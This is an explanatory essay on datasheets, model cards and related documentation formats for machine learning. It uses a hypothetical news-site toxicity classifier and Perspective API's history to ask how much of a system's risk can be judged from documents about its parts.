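# Documenting machine learning systems: judging risk from the parts and from the whole

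## Datasets, models, systems and the documents that describe them

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Often one group collects the examples, another trains the software on them and a third puts the result to use. Until recently these groups had no standard way to pass on what they knew, but since 2018 researchers have proposed several kinds of document for this. The best known are the datasheet, a set of answers to questions about how a dataset was made and how people should use it, and the model card, a short account of a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits.

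In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) argued that without information about datasets, even machine learning experts cannot say with any certainty when a model might fail badly. Critics answer that each document covers one part, while harm to people comes from the whole system in which that part is used. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count model-focused documentation among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" of AI safety work.

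### An example: comments on a news site

Readers of a hypothetical news site post about 10,000 comments a day. The editors want to keep abuse off the site but cannot read every comment before it appears, so they use a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates whether a comment is abusive.

The classifier began as a dataset, a collection of examples. This one contained 200,000 old comments, each labelled "toxic" or "not toxic" by paid raters. The site's engineers then trained a model on the dataset. A model consists of its parameters, which are a long list of numbers, and its architecture, which is a fixed recipe for combining those numbers with an input. During training, a computer runs the comments through the model, compares the results with the raters' labels and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The parameters usually stay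 fixed after training. The model then gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely people are to find the comment toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a crude joke that almost everyone dislikes may score higher than a politely worded threat.

The engineers chose a threshold of 0.8 for the model's score. A comment that scores lower appears at once, and any other comment waits for a human reviewer. On an ordinary day about 500 comments wait, and the site's two reviewers can read 250 each. They apply the site's policy, a page of written rules that forbids some things the raters never looked for, such as posting a stranger's home address. Anyone whose comment they reject can appeal to an editor. The training comments, the model, the threshold, the reviewers, the appeals and the policy are all components, meaning parts that somebody could examine separately.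 The deployed AI system is all of these components working together on the live site. Its deployment context is the place where it operates, its users, and the workflow and rules it operates under.

Real sites have worked much like this. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for an older version of its software for news comments, gives the same default threshold of 0.8, but the software first warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a moderator. The scores came from Perspective API, a service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) includes a model card for Perspective's classifier. The training data included comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, labelled by crowdworkers, and the card's list of uses includes "Not intended for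 fully automated moderation." According to Jigsaw, the *New York Times* used a moderation tool in which models assist human reviewers. Perspective is closing, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Any site that still depends on it will have to replace that component while keeping the rest of its system.

### Risk, hazard and risk assessment

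In ordinary speech, a risk is anything that might go wrong. The EU's 2024 AI Act defines it more narrowly, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), so a rare but grave harm can count as much as a common, mild one. Some management standards use the word more loosely. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) point out that under ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, a risk can be a good or bad departure from expectations. Writers on safety normally use the word only for bad ones.

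Two definitions of "hazard" are in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that an advanced AI system is safe, defines it as a potential source of harm. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in defining it as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that leads to a loss when the surroundings are bad enough. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses nearly the same wording. A loss is an outcome that the affected people do not want, such as an injury, a cost or an exclusion.

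The difference shows up on the news site. Suppose the model gives high scores to harmless comments that contain the word "gay". This fault is realistic, since Mitchell and colleagues found that the first version of Perspective's classifier performed poorly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". When a heated story about same-sex marriage breaks, readers post 20,000 comments. The model scores a tenth of them at 0.8 or above, so 2,000 comments wait for two reviewers who can read 500. By the time the reviewers reach the rest, many gay readers have missed the chance to take part in a debate about themselves.

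The model's behavior is already a hazard under the short definition, and an engineer could find it by testing the model on its own. Under Leveson's definition, the hazard is the state of the site, in which civil comments from one group sit in a queue that nobody can clear. The breaking story creates the adverse conditions, and the loss is the group's exclusion. To find that hazard, the engineer also has to know how many reviewers there are and how fast they read, because the same model would do much less damage with four times as many reviewers.

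Risk assessment means finding hazards, estimating how likely and how severe the harms from them are, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. A component-level assessment judges risk from the properties of one dataset or model, tested apart from its use. A system-level assessment starts from how the assembled system behaves, or could behave, in its deployment context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety management begins with scoping the system and its context. Both kinds of assessment begin the same way, so someone has to decide what the system includes.

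### Three boundaries that writers call "the system"

People draw the line between an AI model and an AI system in very different places. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and concluded that the boundary between the two is unclear. Most of the official definitions derive from those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which changed its own wording between 2019 and 2024.

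The narrowest usage covers **the model with its software**. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI system" for a trained model, perhaps with input and output filters, that is ready for a developer to build into a product. Similarly, under Recital 97 of the European AI Act (text at *AI Act Documents*), a model is an essential component that becomes a system only with further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which usually count as systems because they usually have some form of interface. As a working rule for today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that the model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects them. By that rule, the news site's threshold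 belongs to the system because a person chose it and no training process produced it. An engineer can lower it from 0.8 to 0.6 and fill the queue without changing the model.

A wider boundary includes **the product with its users**. On the news site, that adds the reviewers, the commenters and the people who appeal. It has been unclear for years whether humans belong inside the boundary. Sun and colleagues trace the doubt to the OECD's 2019 framework, in which a system needs something that acts on the world, and a human can fill that role. By that definition, a program that calculates credit scores would be only one part of a system, and the bank employee who approves the loan would be another. The Coral Project's rewrite step shows why the users matter. A commenter who gets a warning may calm down, or may keep the insult and change the spelling until the score drops, and nobody can tell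 which from the model alone.

The widest boundary encloses **the whole organisation and its setting**. Kroll and colleagues include data pipelines, interfaces and logs, as well as how managers frame the problem, the review and approval process, purchasing, incentives, cultural beliefs, and political and economic forces. They draw the boundary this widely because they regard safety as an emergent property, which arises from interactions between parts. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also includes technical, social and institutional components. This approach comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around accidents in complex technology. The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), describes the field as covering organisational structures and human factors alongside hardware and software.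 For the news site, this boundary includes the policy, the budget that pays for two reviewers rather than eight, and whoever has the authority to change the threshold on a bad night.

Drawing a narrow boundary around a system makes it easier to test. An engineer can test a model and its filters in an afternoon and repeat the test next month, while no one could list every economic force that acts on a newsroom. But a narrow boundary can leave out the thing being assessed. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) uses Selbst and colleagues' term "Framing Trap" for this mistake, in which a researcher tries to enforce fairness without modeling the whole system in which it has to hold.

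Courts and regulators have also had to choose between acting on a model and acting on the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that the application's own components had led the model to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the collection of personal data for training, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues note that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

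"AI system", where no narrower boundary is named, means the model together with the software, safeguards, people and organisation through which it is used.

### The electronics datasheet

The idea of documenting the parts came from electronics. Manufacturers publish a datasheet for practically every component they sell, from resistors to processors. Gebru and colleagues reproduce one for a small capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. It lists the operating temperature range, the tolerance on the stated capacitance, the dimensions and the pin connections. Its graphs show how the part's properties change with temperature, frequency and time, with one graph covering 1,000 hours. Datasheets can run from two pages for a resistor to more than fifty for a family of microcontrollers.

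Gebru and colleagues suggest several reasons why datasheets took hold in hardware. A hardware builder would never buy a part without one, because there would be no other way to know how the part would operate. A seller who has not ruled out a dangerous use may be liable if the part fails in that use. Parts can also be tested against shared standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission, founded in 1906, had about 9,000 in force by 2018, including more than ten on resistors. Machine learning had little of this. People trained models on datasets without knowing the datasets' limits, and Gebru and colleagues concede that liability for a failure may be hard to trace to a dataset.

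Gebru and colleagues conceded that an electronic component ends up inside a larger product whose purpose "may be far removed from the task of that component", and they said the same of datasets and models. A small deviation that looks insignificant in isolation can then have dire consequences when the part interacts with the rest. Critics of component documents rely on this premise, which was already in the founding paper. Gebru and colleagues concluded instead that, if small deviations matter, builders need accurate information about each part and the conditions it suits. For instance, a resistor's temperature range matters far more under high voltage than on a computer's motherboard.

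In electronics that conclusion is strong, because the engineer who reads the datasheet also has a circuit diagram and well-tested laws for calculating what the circuit will do. The news site's editors have no comparable formula for calculating how many people will be wrongly silenced when a model with a known error rate is combined with two tired reviewers and an evening of angry comments. Gebru and colleagues themselves warned that a model's behaviour on a benchmark, a standard test, may be very weak evidence of its behaviour in a different setting.

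### Chronology, 2018 to 2026

The 2018 paper called for a parallel "datasheet for models", and model cards followed within the year. Companies later began to publish system cards, which describe an AI system as released. Legal requirements came after that. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the AI Act's annexes on documentation, and *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the dates of the code and guidelines that followed.

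| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | *Datasheets for Datasets*, first version |
| 2018 | Dataset Nutrition Label, Data Statements, FactSheets |
| October 2018 | *Model Cards for Model Reporting* |
| December 2021 | *Datasheets for Datasets*, journal version |
| June 2022 | Data Cards |
| January 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (US National Institute of Standards and Technology) |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 System Card (OpenAI) |
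| 2024 | EU AI Act, with Annexes XI and XII on general-purpose models |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| July 2026 | EU guidelines on the AI Act's transparency obligations |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states that documentation does not reduce risk directly. It helps when people use it to understand a system and act on what they learn, but how to design documents that reliably have this effect is still an open problem, according to the paper. An editor at the news site could have a flawless datasheet for the training comments and a flawless model card and still not know that 1,500 comments will be waiting on the night of a big story. How much of a system's risk can people learn from documents about its parts, and what must they learn in other ways?

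## What datasheets and model cards are designed to record

The papers that introduced datasheets and model cards describe each field the documents should contain and include finished examples. Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to help people who make datasets think harder about them and people who use datasets choose better. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to keep trained models out of settings that don't suit them. Both documents include some questions for the maker about harm, but neither group offered its document as a full assessment of risk.

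### The questions in a datasheet

A datasheet consists of written answers to about fifty questions, in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs that researchers, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, released in 2007. The table gives one or two questions from each group, in shortened form, with the answers.

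| Group | Sample question | Answer for Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the creators make the dataset? | To study face recognition in uncontrolled photographs: do two pictures show the same person? |
| Composition | How many instances are there? Which subpopulations? | 13,233 images of 5,749 people; 77.5% male, 83.5% White |
| Collection process | Did the people in the data consent? | No; the pictures were already public in online news |
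| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | What did the creators do to the raw data? | Software found the faces, a person removed its mistakes, and the names came from captions |
| Uses | For which tasks is the dataset unsuitable? | High-stakes tasks, such as law enforcement |
| Distribution | Under what licence can others use it? | None; the newspapers hold the copyright in the pictures |
| Maintenance | Who hosts the dataset, and is there a list of errors? | The University of Massachusetts; yes, on the dataset's website |

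A datasheet can add much that a dataset's original release left out. The 2007 release had no demographic figures. The datasheet's figures come from a later study, in which three crowdworkers judged the age, gender and race of the person in each image. Only 1.57% of the people are 20 or younger, so an engineer who wants to recognise schoolchildren can rule out the dataset from that figure alone.

The account of the processing is also useful, because someone who looks through the finished dataset cannot see the faces that were left out. The creators ran a standard program, the Viola-Jones face detector, over the news pictures and kept only the faces it found. As a result, the dataset has few faces seen from the side, above or below, and the datasheet includes a warning that the detector may also make systematic errors by race, gender or age.

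Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets mainly for dataset creators and consumers. They recommend that creators read every question before collecting any data, then answer each group of questions when they reach the stage it covers, so that they think about consent, for example, while they can still ask for it. Consumers, who might train or test a model on the dataset, use the answers to decide whether it fits their task. The answers may also help policymakers, people whose data is in the dataset, and researchers who want to build a similar dataset without access to the original.

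The example also shows that a datasheet written too late can leave questions unanswered. Gebru and colleagues did not make Labeled Faces in the Wild, and they compiled its datasheet years later from papers and the dataset's website. They had to answer "Unknown" to the questions of whether an ethics board had reviewed the project, whether anyone had notified the people in the pictures, and whether anyone had analysed the likely effects on them.

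### Why people fill in a datasheet by hand

Gebru and colleagues say that creators should not automate their answers, even though software could produce some of them in seconds, because automation would defeat the aim of making creators reflect. They add that a creator who writes the answers by hand can still change how the dataset is made. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they warn against treating the list as a checklist. Microsoft distributes a version of the questions as a template and invites creators to add, revise or remove questions to suit their circumstances.

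This argument is convincing for creators but weaker for consumers. A consumer who wants to know how many pictures a dataset contains is better off with a program's count than a researcher's, which is more prone to error. But no program can tell the consumer why the creators chose news photographs.

An early draft of the datasheet questions had a section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations". Gebru and colleagues gave the questions to product teams at two large US technology companies and found that teams were likely to skip legal and ethical questions that were grouped together, so the researchers moved each question to the stage where it arises. Consent now comes under collection, sensitive information under composition, and unfair treatment under uses. The draft also asked whether a dataset complied with regulations. Outside lawyers prompted the researchers to ask instead for facts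 that bear on compliance, so that engineers do not have to make legal judgments.

The change probably gets reluctant teams to give more answers, but it also leaves the datasheet without a section where someone has to weigh those answers together and decide whether the dataset is acceptable. A reader of the six-page datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild has to look in three different parts to learn that the people pictured did not consent, that most of them are White men, and that police should not rely on the dataset.

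### The nine sections of a model card

A model card is shorter, at one or two pages, and Mitchell and colleagues divide it into nine sections. "Model details" covers the developer, date, version, type of model and licence. "Intended use" covers the main uses and users, and out-of-scope uses. The paper bases the idea of listing out-of-scope uses partly on warning labels on food and toys. One sample warning is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or a piece of one.

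Under "factors", the developer lists whatever might change how well the model works, such as groups of people, instruments like the camera that took a picture, or the environment. Face detection, for example, often gets worse in dim light or humid air. The developer states which factors seem relevant and which ones the tests covered, and explains any difference between the two. Under "metrics", the developer reports the performance measures, any decision threshold, and how they estimated the uncertainty.

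One section describes the evaluation data and another describes the training data. The training data section can be brief, since a company may be unwilling or unable to disclose that data. Mitchell and colleagues want the evaluation data to include difficult cases as well as typical ones. If a model will be used in a workplace with a very uniform staff, they suggest also testing it on people unlike that staff, such as children and the elderly. The "quantitative analyses" section gives the results, and the last two sections are "ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations".

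The results are the core of a model card. Mitchell and colleagues ask for a disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group or condition, because a good average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. Readers need to understand four error rates to interpret these results.

### Four ways to count a model's errors

On an ordinary day, the hypothetical news site receives 10,000 comments. With a threshold of 0.8, 500 of them wait for a reviewer. Careful raters who read all 10,000 would call 600 toxic.

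| | Toxic according to raters | Civil according to raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores 0.8 or more (comment waits) | 400 | 100 false positives | 500 |
| Model scores below 0.8 (comment appears) | 200 false negatives | 9,300 | 9,500 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. All four rates come from the same 300 mistakes, and they differ only in what one divides by:

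- The false positive rate is the share of civil comments that the model holds back: 100 of 9,400, or 1.1%.
- The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it lets through: 200 of 600, or 33%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of held comments that are in fact civil: 100 of 500, or 20%.
- The false omission rate is the share of published comments that are in fact toxic: 200 of 9,500, or 2.1%.

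Different people care about different error rates. A polite commenter wants a low false positive rate, while a reviewer notices the false discovery rate, because it means that one in five flagged comments did not need to be stopped. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about surveillance, where the people who run a system may want few false negatives and the people under surveillance may want few false positives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers report all four rates and explain which ones they prioritized.

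A model satisfies the fairness criterion called equality of opportunity if its false negative rate is the same for every group. If its false positive rate is also the same for every group, it satisfies equality of odds.

Even these figures depend partly on the test data. Suppose the engineers had tested the same model on 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, and its false positive and false negative rates had stayed the same. It would then hold back about 3,333 toxic comments and 53 civil ones, for a false discovery rate of 1.6%. On a very friendly site with only 60 toxic comments in 10,000, it would hold back 40 toxic comments and about 106 civil ones, for a rate of 73%. Reviewers would therefore see very different proportions of civil comments in the three cases, even though the model is the same.

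Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Their paper, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reports that Jigsaw normalised the tool's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a balance unlike that of any real collection of comments. A site that copies a threshold from a document therefore still needs to count the tool's errors on its own comments.

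### Unitary and intersectional results

A unitary result describes how a model performs for a group defined by one characteristic, such as women or people over 60, while an intersectional result covers a combination, such as women over 60. Mitchell and colleagues explain the difference with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others claimed that the company discriminated against Black women. The court reasoned that General Motors could not have done so because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all White and the Black factory workers were all men. Looking at hiring for women and for Black people separately can therefore miss discrimination against Black women.

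A model can perform well on each of two groups but poorly on people who belong to both, and one can only find this out by testing the combination. Each combination contains fewer examples, so the estimates are less reliable. This is why Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals, which show how much a result could vary by chance.

Deciding who belongs to which group is also a problem. Mitchell and colleagues prefer datasets in which people have described their own race or gender, or in which the labels clearly record how others perceived them. They acknowledge that it is not always clear whether a dataset should have such labels.

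### The card for a smiling detector

Mitchell and colleagues include two example model cards, the simpler of which describes a model that classifies faces in photographs as smiling or not smiling. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built the model in 2018 and tested it on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity pictures. Its listed uses, particularly for younger audiences, include adding cartoon smiles to photographs, describing pictures to blind people and finding smiling photos in a collection. The card lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use because the people who labelled the pictures looked only at the shape of the face and did not know how anyone felt.

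The results give all four error rates, at a threshold of 0.5, for men, women, younger people, older people, and each combination of gender and age. Men have a higher false negative rate than women, so the model misses a larger share of men's smiles. Older men have a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, which means the model is more often wrong when it labels an older man as smiling than when it labels anyone else that way.

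Intersectional results are meant to reveal findings like the second one. Mitchell and colleagues draw practical advice from it, based only on tests of the model. They suggest that the model may not suit a diverse audience, that it may be most useful for jobs like finding "fun moments" in a photo collection, and that more training pictures of older men might help.

The card also records what the tests left out. It lists race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as possibly relevant, but the evaluation covers only gender and age, because CelebA had labels for those. The card therefore gives no results for environmental factors such as lighting and humidity. Its definitions of the false discovery and false omission rates also mix up which predictions each rate counts, an error that shows how easily such documents can confuse readers.

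### The card for Perspective's toxicity classifier

The second card covers the classifier that many news sites have used. Mitchell and colleagues give its definition of a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make you leave a discussion". The intended uses include supporting human moderators and giving people feedback as they write. The card rules out fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals.

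For the tests on this card, the testers created artificial sentences by inserting different identity terms into templates, so that the same friendly or hostile sentence appears about different groups, such as gay people and Muslims. They did this because real comments about frequently attacked groups are disproportionately abusive, which makes it hard to tell whether a model reacts to the abuse or to the name of the group. One drawback listed on the card is that the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments.

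The card also uses a different metric from the smiling detector's, a variant of AUC called pinned AUC. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen civil one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For pinned AUC, the testers mix comments about one group with comments about all groups. If the model scores every comment about gay people too high, some civil comments about them will score above toxic comments about other groups, and the pinned AUC will drop.

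By this measure the fifth version treated the identity terms far more equally than the first. Rieder and Skop (2021) describe one of the remedies in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, a study of how Jigsaw built Perspective and how sites use it. The developers added Wikipedia articles containing the affected terms to the training data, assuming such articles are not toxic, until the terms no longer appeared mainly in abusive text. Mitchell and colleagues think model cards could help teams find biases like this earlier. One strength of testing a component is that a fix to the model reaches every site that uses it.

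But pinned AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, and an engineer at the news site needs to choose one. The card doesn't show how many civil comments a threshold of 0.8 would hold back. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that digital cards ideally have a slider that shows the results at different thresholds.

The warning against full automation is harder to apply than it looks. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, explained that the models make too many errors, and recommended the tool for helping moderators choose what to review. On the hypothetical news site, reviewers read every comment that the model holds back, which seems to follow the warning, but 9,500 comments a day appear without any human having read them, and 200 of those are toxic. It is unclear from the card whether that counts as fully automated moderation.

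### What other formats add

Several groups proposed their own documents at about the same time, mostly for datasets. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) describes data statements as written summaries of the populations that a dataset represents, which let a developer notice, for example, that the people who wrote the training text differ from the people who will use the product. Who labelled the data may also matter, including the labellers' native language and social class.

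Holland and colleagues, who propose a nutrition label for datasets, take the opposite view of automation from Gebru and colleagues. Their prototype has seven modules and handled only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows. People write the descriptions of the source and the variables, while software can compute the statistics and draw the plots. One module compares a column with outside data such as a census, which might reveal that a harmless-looking column is a stand-in for income. Holland and colleagues warn against treating the outside data as the truth.

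In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe two years of work with 12 teams at a large technology company. They helped the teams write 22 cards and distilled a template that covers 31 aspects of a dataset. They distinguish the "producers" of a dataset from "agents", who decide whether and how to use it, and "users", who see only the finished product. They designed Data Cards for agents and recommend other kinds of explanation for users. Mitchell and colleagues had a wider readership in mind for model cards, since they expected that people affected by a model might use its card to seek a remedy.

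Case studies from the same project offer some support for the idea that documenting a dataset changes it. Pushkarna and colleagues report that creators found unexpected ways to improve their datasets, for instance by asking why so many values were "unknown". The inventors helped these teams, so the cases show that such reflection can happen, but not how often it does.

*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a machine-readable format for describing datasets. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains how it works. Croissant extends Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web content, to cover a dataset's files, structure and meaning, and it leaves the data itself unchanged. Search engines can then find the dataset wherever it is published, and common machine learning software can load it directly. The format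 is compatible with the case for writing datasheets by hand, because Gebru and colleagues never meant datasheets to replace technical schemas.

Unlike the other early proposals, FactSheets describe more than one component. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), all then at IBM, proposed a document for an entire AI service. Their example is a service that translates speech from one language into speech in another, which may need one model to recognise the words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result. They give this reason for documenting the whole service: "Systems composed of safe components may be unsafe". They add that it may also be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components.

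A FactSheet is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. Sample questions cover the intended use of the output, the test methods, expected performance on unfamiliar data and resistance to deliberate attacks. Suppliers can add results later but cannot delete old ones, and any change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet. If a service includes another company's model, its FactSheet should ideally include that company's FactSheet.

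A FactSheet covers more than a model card, but it is still limited to the service that a supplier sells and leaves out the customer's staff, workload and rules. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that customers may use a service for purposes the supplier never intended, innocently or maliciously, and that a FactSheet cannot fully prevent this. They suggest that a FactSheet could form the basis of a service contract, which would at least put the intended use in writing.

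More recent formats document the tests used to evaluate models. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) argues that model cards include performance figures but no structured account of how the developers obtained them. Two tests of "reasoning" may measure different things, and a reader who sees only the scores would not know. The paper's questionnaire has 27 questions about who made a test and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how far one can trust it.

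Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a tool that automatically collects published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and traces each score back to what the testers measured. In one of their examples, a score of 0.994 for the model GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. This makes the numbers on a model card easier to trust and compare, although even a perfectly documented benchmark tests only the model and not the place where somebody will use it.

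The original designs largely leave out security. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) found little about it in existing documentation standards and proposed an extra section for both datasheets and model cards. The FactSheet, which includes a question about attacks, is a partial exception.

### Fields that reach beyond the component

Several fields in datasheets and model cards concern the setting in which people will use the dataset or model, but the maker can supply only part of the answer to each.

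| Field | Document | What the maker can record | What depends on the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable and unsuitable tasks | Datasheet | A dataset of faces is unsuitable for law enforcement | Whether a police force uses it anyway |
| Possible harms from future uses | Datasheet | Few examples of people under 20 | What happens to a teenager after a wrong match |
| Intended uses and users | Model card | Helping human moderators | How many moderators a site employs |
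| Out-of-scope uses | Model card | Fully automated moderation | Whether reviewers read comments or just click "reject" |
| Environment and instruments | Model card | Accuracy in dim light or with a certain camera | The actual lighting and cameras |
| Risks and harms | Model card | Which groups might suffer more errors | How often errors occur, and whether anyone can appeal |

The field for risks and harms is the most ambitious. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to identify who might be harmed, and how likely and how large the harm would be. The AI Act defines risk in nearly the same terms, so the field in effect calls for a system-level assessment from someone who may have only the model. On the news site, the harm to gay readers depended on a breaking story and two overworked reviewers, and the classifier's developer knew about neither. Mitchell and colleagues seem aware of this difficulty,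 because they allow developers to write that they considered the risks but could not determine them.

Neither of the example cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" contains an estimate of how likely or how serious any harm would be. Under ethical considerations, the smiling detector's card notes that the pictures show public figures and that the researchers inferred no new information about them. The toxicity card lists values such as inclusivity and privacy, and explains that the model ignores a commenter's history for privacy reasons.

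The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild has a similar weakness. When asked about possible harms from future uses, Gebru and colleagues answer that the risk is minimal because the data was already public. This addresses the people in the photographs, but not strangers whom a face recognition system trained on the photographs might misidentify. Their next answer advises against use in law enforcement, which suggests that they had this danger in mind.

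These fields therefore record what the maker foresees. Perspective shows how far actual use can differ from that. Each customer decides what to do with the scores, and Rieder and Skop found a wide range of uses. The commenting service Disqus showed the scores as tags on a moderator's screen, the newspaper *El País* warned people before they posted, and a browser add-on called Tune let readers hide comments above a toxicity level they chose. The same error has different consequences in each case. A civil comment with a high score might take a moderator on Disqus a few seconds to review, while Tune hides it from some readers and its writer never finds out.

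Researchers have also used Perspective in ways that its model card doesn't list as intended uses. Besides 18 critiques, Hartmann and colleagues counted 83 papers that tested Perspective against other classifiers, 50 that used it to measure online discussion, 29 that used it to filter training text for large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots) and 61 that used it to grade what such models write. The card doesn't exclude these uses, since it refers to "a wide range of use cases" and gives two as examples.

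Some of the new uses went badly. When other researchers compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets from the US Congress, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier was built to detect toxicity, which differs from political incivility, and no test on the card could have revealed problems with a use its makers had not considered.

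Changes to the model also caused problems. The model card format was adequate here, but Jigsaw's practice fell short of it. Mitchell and colleagues had stressed that every new release needs an updated card. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting researchers stay on a fixed version. When one team rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%, and a published ranking of 37 language models changed order. In 2021, Rieder and Skop could find only one public model card, for the English toxicity model, even though the service already offered other attributes and languages.

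### Limits that the inventors state themselves

Gebru and colleagues write that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains. Their own example, a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, gives the number of people in the dataset as 5,749 in one answer and 5,649 in a table two pages later. The first figure must be correct, because the datasheet also lists 1,680 people with two or more images and 4,069 with one. A careful reader can catch that mistake by adding two numbers, but most false statements in a datasheet would be much harder to catch.

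The toxicity card has a subtler problem of this kind, because the model learned from labels that did not match the card's definition of toxicity. The card defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the raters' instructions counted either condition as enough. Someone who read only the card could not have known this.

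Gebru and colleagues also concede that creators cannot anticipate every use or misuse of a dataset. Finding unwanted bias often requires demographic labels that the creators don't have, sometimes for good privacy reasons. Many datasets are copied from websites, and nobody can go back and ask for consent. Datasets that change constantly need different questions. A datasheet also takes time to write and may expose a company to legal risk, which gives the company a reason to write less.

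Mitchell and colleagues write that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They think it unlikely, at least in the near term, that any standard could be strict enough to stop cards from presenting misleading results. They describe the model card as "one transparency tool among many", alongside others such as outside audits, tests designed to make the model fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

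"Model Cards for Model Reporting" states that a model card should accompany a model after a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits of using or releasing the model outweigh the foreseeable risks. The paper therefore assumes that somebody has already assessed the risk, and the nine sections it proposes for a model card contain no method for doing so.

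## Surveys of finished documents and studies of the people who write and read them

Anyone can publish a model with a one-sentence model card or no card at all, although Mitchell and colleagues assumed that a careful review would come before every card. Several research groups have tallied what developers write in these documents, and a few have run experiments on the people who write or read them.

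### Model cards on Hugging Face in 2022

Most of the counts come from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. It labels the text file on a model's page "Model Card" and offers a template, but it doesn't check what the file contains. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, or 42.8%, had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

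Liang and colleagues used a program to identify each card's sections by searching the card's headings and text for keywords. A mention of CO2, for instance, counted as a section on environmental impact.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

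Developers usually described how they had trained a model but seldom described its limits. One likely reason is that they already knew the training settings but would have had to investigate the limits. Hugging Face's research on its users, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that people had the most trouble writing the sections on limitations and uses.

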